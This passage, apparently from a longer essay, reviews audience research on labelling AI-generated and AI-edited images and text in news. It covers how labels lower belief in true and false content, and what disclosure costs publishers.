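The report also found that audiences were more comfortable with AI tools they had used themselves. This makes their acceptance of an edit a poor guide to whether it misleads. Someone who enlarges her holiday pictures with AI may see nothing wrong with a newspaper doing the same, because she has never noticed the program adding details that weren't in the original, such as a railing.

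There is less evidence on light edits to real photographs. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held online focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the US for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Between two and five participants thought that minor AI edits, such as filters or background enhancements, didn't need a label, since people have used ordinary filters for years without one. Between six and nine wanted a label on every AI edit, because it's hard to tell whether even a subtle edit has changed the meaning. The European Commission moved between similar positions when it revised its draft guidelines.

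### What people read into a label

A label can describe how a picture was made or warn that it may mislead. In 2023 Ziv Epstein, David Rand and two colleagues tested which words people associate with each kind of content. According to MIT Sloan, people associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" most with misleading content, whether or not AI had produced it, and most people had a reasonable idea of what "AI" meant.

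In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) measured how labels affect belief. In two experiments in late 2023, they showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claims.

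*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports a similar experiment from April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw twelve posts, half with AI images and half with real photographs, and judged whether the events had happened.

| Label | Country and year | Fall in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | US, 2023 | 0.14 |
| "False" | US, 2023 | 0.23 |
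| "Manipulated" | US, 2023 | 0.27 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | US, 2023 | 0.34 |
| "AI-generated" | Germany, 2025 | 0.27 |
| "Misleading" | Germany, 2025 | 0.28 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Falls in belief of 0.14 and 0.34 standard deviations are modest. If belief follows a normal curve, the first would move someone from the middle of 100 people, ranked from most to least sceptical, to about 44th, and the second to about 37th.

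Every label lowered belief, including those that only described how the image was made. Participants in the American experiments said that even the "AI-generated" label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. Relying on the label this way worked in those experiments because every image was misleading, but it would often lead to wrong judgments about other AI images.

In the German experiment, the smaller text of the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI, so the experiment compared an AI label with an AI label plus a warning. The warning added almost nothing, but this doesn't prove that wording makes no difference. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general reason for caution and don't think much about its words.

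Wording mattered more for sharing. In the first American experiment, the "Manipulated" and "False" labels made people less willing to share the post, while the "AI-generated" label had little effect.

### Doubt in the wrong place

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. However, they did not take the label to mean "false".

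This assumption is a problem for anyone who uses AI lightly. If a journal put "AI-generated" on the Brazilian chemist's paper because a program had smoothed her English, many readers would think a machine wrote it. The label would then fail the effect test itself, because it would mislead readers about how she made the work.

Höltervennhoff's team found a similar problem with pictures. In April 2025 they asked 1,354 people to judge 24 posts, twelve with AI images and twelve with photographs. Half the claims in each group were true. About a third of the participants saw no labels, about a third saw a label on every AI image, and the rest saw some labels in the wrong places.

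Labels helped a little when a false claim came with an AI image, the case that lawmakers worry about most. People correctly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims that came with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs.

The researchers measured how well people told true claims from false ones overall:

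d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims she accepts, and z turns each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts both equally often scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Because participants were generally reluctant to call anything true, a score of 0.47 means accepting about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and 0.41 means about 40% and 25%. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but people had hoped labels would raise the score.

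False claims presented with real photographs deserve more attention than they usually get. On a platform that labels AI images, Ami Vitale's photographs from Guinea-Bissau would have no label, and some viewers would take that as a small reason to believe the false story about Nigeria that accompanied them.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* covers two larger experiments with political news posts and 11,044 people. The labels lowered belief in the posts even when the claims were true, and people saw unlabelled content as more authentic when other posts had labels.

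In Germany this second effect was about a fifth as large as a label's effect on its own image. It was clear only for real photographs, and the smaller effect for unlabelled AI images may have been chance. This makes it less worrying than it sounds, because a viewer who trusts a real photograph a bit more is usually right, as long as the caption is true.

Some experiments had different results. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed how much human involvement people perceived, but not whether they thought the images were true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI disclosure made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible. In Höltervennhoff's survey, however, false claims lost credibility. The results may differ because the experiment used science posts rather than news pictures, but that is a guess.

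Labeling text as AI-generated may not protect readers from bad arguments. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) bases the finding in its title on a survey of 1,601 Americans. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a nationally representative sample of UK adults, likewise reports limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. Readers can apparently judge an article less accurate because of its label and still agree with it.

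### Ten minutes on a screen

Participants in both the German experiment and Höltervennhoff's survey typically finished in about ten minutes. They knew their task was to judge whether posts were true, which few people do while scrolling. The researchers also blurred the account names, so participants could not tell whether a picture came from a news agency or a stranger. These choices made sense for isolating the effect of a label, but they make it hard to predict how people would respond to the same label under a newspaper photograph.

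A more serious gap for light editing is that nearly all the labelled images in the experiments were wholly generated or visibly altered. We can therefore infer little about how people would react to a label on a real photograph with one bystander erased.

The samples have limits too. The German participants were 31 years old on average, and only 3% placed themselves on the right. The Reuters Institute's panels tend to over-represent educated and politically active people, and the institute doesn't treat differences of two points or less as meaningful. Wittenberg's team ran their experiments when many Americans knew little about generative AI. By mid-2025, a third of people in the six countries the institute surveyed used it every week. People may now read an "AI-generated" label differently, or have stopped noticing it. Some respondents in Wittenberg's experiments missed the label even though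 they had only one post to look at.

For these reasons, the exact sizes of the effects are unreliable. The finding that AI labels can make people doubt true content is more reliable, because separate teams found it with headlines and with images, and in several countries.

### What it costs to be open

Audiences may judge people more harshly for disclosing their use of AI. Half of the people in Höltervennhoff's focus groups said they would think less of content with an AI label, and others thought disclosure could make a website or company look less credible.

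Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, tested how 1,171 people responded to news images disclosed as AI-made in different ways. The AI images reduced trust in the news organisation however it disclosed them. People reacted better when the organisation said it wanted to protect victims' privacy than when it mentioned saving money or gave no reason. But the study compared the AI images with real photographs, so the organisation may have lost trust for using AI images rather than for disclosing them.

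Evidence is mixed on whether AI labels reduce a post's audience. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label content under EU law, cites research in which engagement fell for posts with AI labels, and notes that this could discourage disclosure. Wittenberg's participants, however, said they were about as willing to share a post with the "AI-generated" label as one without it. What people say they would share may differ from what they do share, so the fall in engagement may still be real.

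In the German figures, the "AI-generated" label lowered an image's authenticity rating by 0.09 points on a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic). A dishonest publisher who leaves the label off while others use it avoids that loss and might gain another 0.01. Nearly all of the advantage therefore comes from avoiding the penalty that honest publishers accept, rather than from the extra credibility of unlabelled images.

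The idea that people conceal more because of this is an inference, since these experiments tested audiences and not the people who decide what to disclose, but it seems reasonable for self-declared labels. *Unspectacular Feed* points out that such labels are reliable only if other people enforce them, because a false declaration takes no effort to make. Automatic marks take the decision away from the publisher, but they also get applied to photos edited only to remove dust.

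Longer explanations of AI use are not a simple solution. For *Reality Re-Imag(in)ed*, Strikovic and Cools (2025) held four focus groups with 25 people in the Netherlands. Participants wanted transparency about AI images and feared losing a shared sense of reality. The paper also cites earlier research on a "transparency paradox", in which audiences ask to know about AI use but expect news organisations to handle it responsibly without burdening them with technical details.

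### Does disclosure make any edit acceptable?

Disclosure is a common defense of an edit, but it only partly satisfies audiences. In figures reported by MediaPost, comfort with AI-generated background footage rose from 28.3% to 60.3% with conditions attached, but disclosure was only one of them. Others were that the footage was generic or showed no people. For virtual presenters, disclosure raised comfort from 6.45% to 9.6%.

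The percentages are probably less precise than their decimals suggest. CAIS's *News Audiences’ Acceptance of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Journalism* (2026) describes how Thomson's team interviewed 60 people in Germany and Australia about 23 uses of AI. If the percentages come from interviews like these, six people changing their answers could move a figure by ten points. The interviews do support the general pattern, since acceptance depended on accuracy and the kind of use as well as transparency.

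A bigger weakness of the defence is that disclosures differ in how much they help. Suppose a viewer sees a portrait of a fisherman holding his net, or some other picture, with one of these notes underneath:

| Note | What she should stop believing | What she can still believe |
|---|---|---|
| "He posed for this portrait" | That he was working when the photographer arrived | His face, his net and the quay |
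| "Made with the help of AI" | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Could mislead" | Something, perhaps everything | Unclear |
| "A reconstruction of the cell, based on one eyewitness" | That a camera was inside the prison | That one person remembers it this way |

The caption about posing corrects one false belief without casting doubt on the rest of the picture. The general AI note doesn't tell the reader what was changed, so she has to doubt everything or nothing. If the photographer only removed dust, she'll probably doubt too much, as Höltervennhoff's participants did with true claims. If he removed a bystander, she may wonder whether the politician is real and not consider that someone is missing.

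A warning that a picture could mislead is useful when a platform or fact-checker puts it on someone else's post. It makes little sense on a publisher's own picture, because an editor who believes a news photograph could mislead readers shouldn't run it.

A precise note can correct what people believe about an edited picture, but it can't always stop them from misusing it. AI versions of the masked officer's face led people to accuse innocent men in Minneapolis. If those pictures had carried the note "AI guessed his mouth and chin", viewers would have known which parts not to trust, but they would still have had a face to search for, and some would have missed the note.

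The White House could likewise have labeled its picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong "AI added these tears." Nobody who read the label would have been deceived, but the only reason left to publish the picture would have been to ridicule her.

More informative labels seem to help when an edit is defensible. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), people found detailed labels on AI images clearer and more trustworthy than basic ones, and engaged with the posts just as much. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that labels should show whether a change matters to the audience, instead of only describing it technically.

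A useful label on an edited photograph would often name the part that changed. *Unspectacular Feed* notes that researchers understand little about how to connect a disclosure to the altered region of a picture. A fairly simple experiment would be to show two groups the edited courthouse photograph, labeled "edited with AI" for one group and "we removed a man from the left edge" for the other, and then ask both who was standing near the politician.
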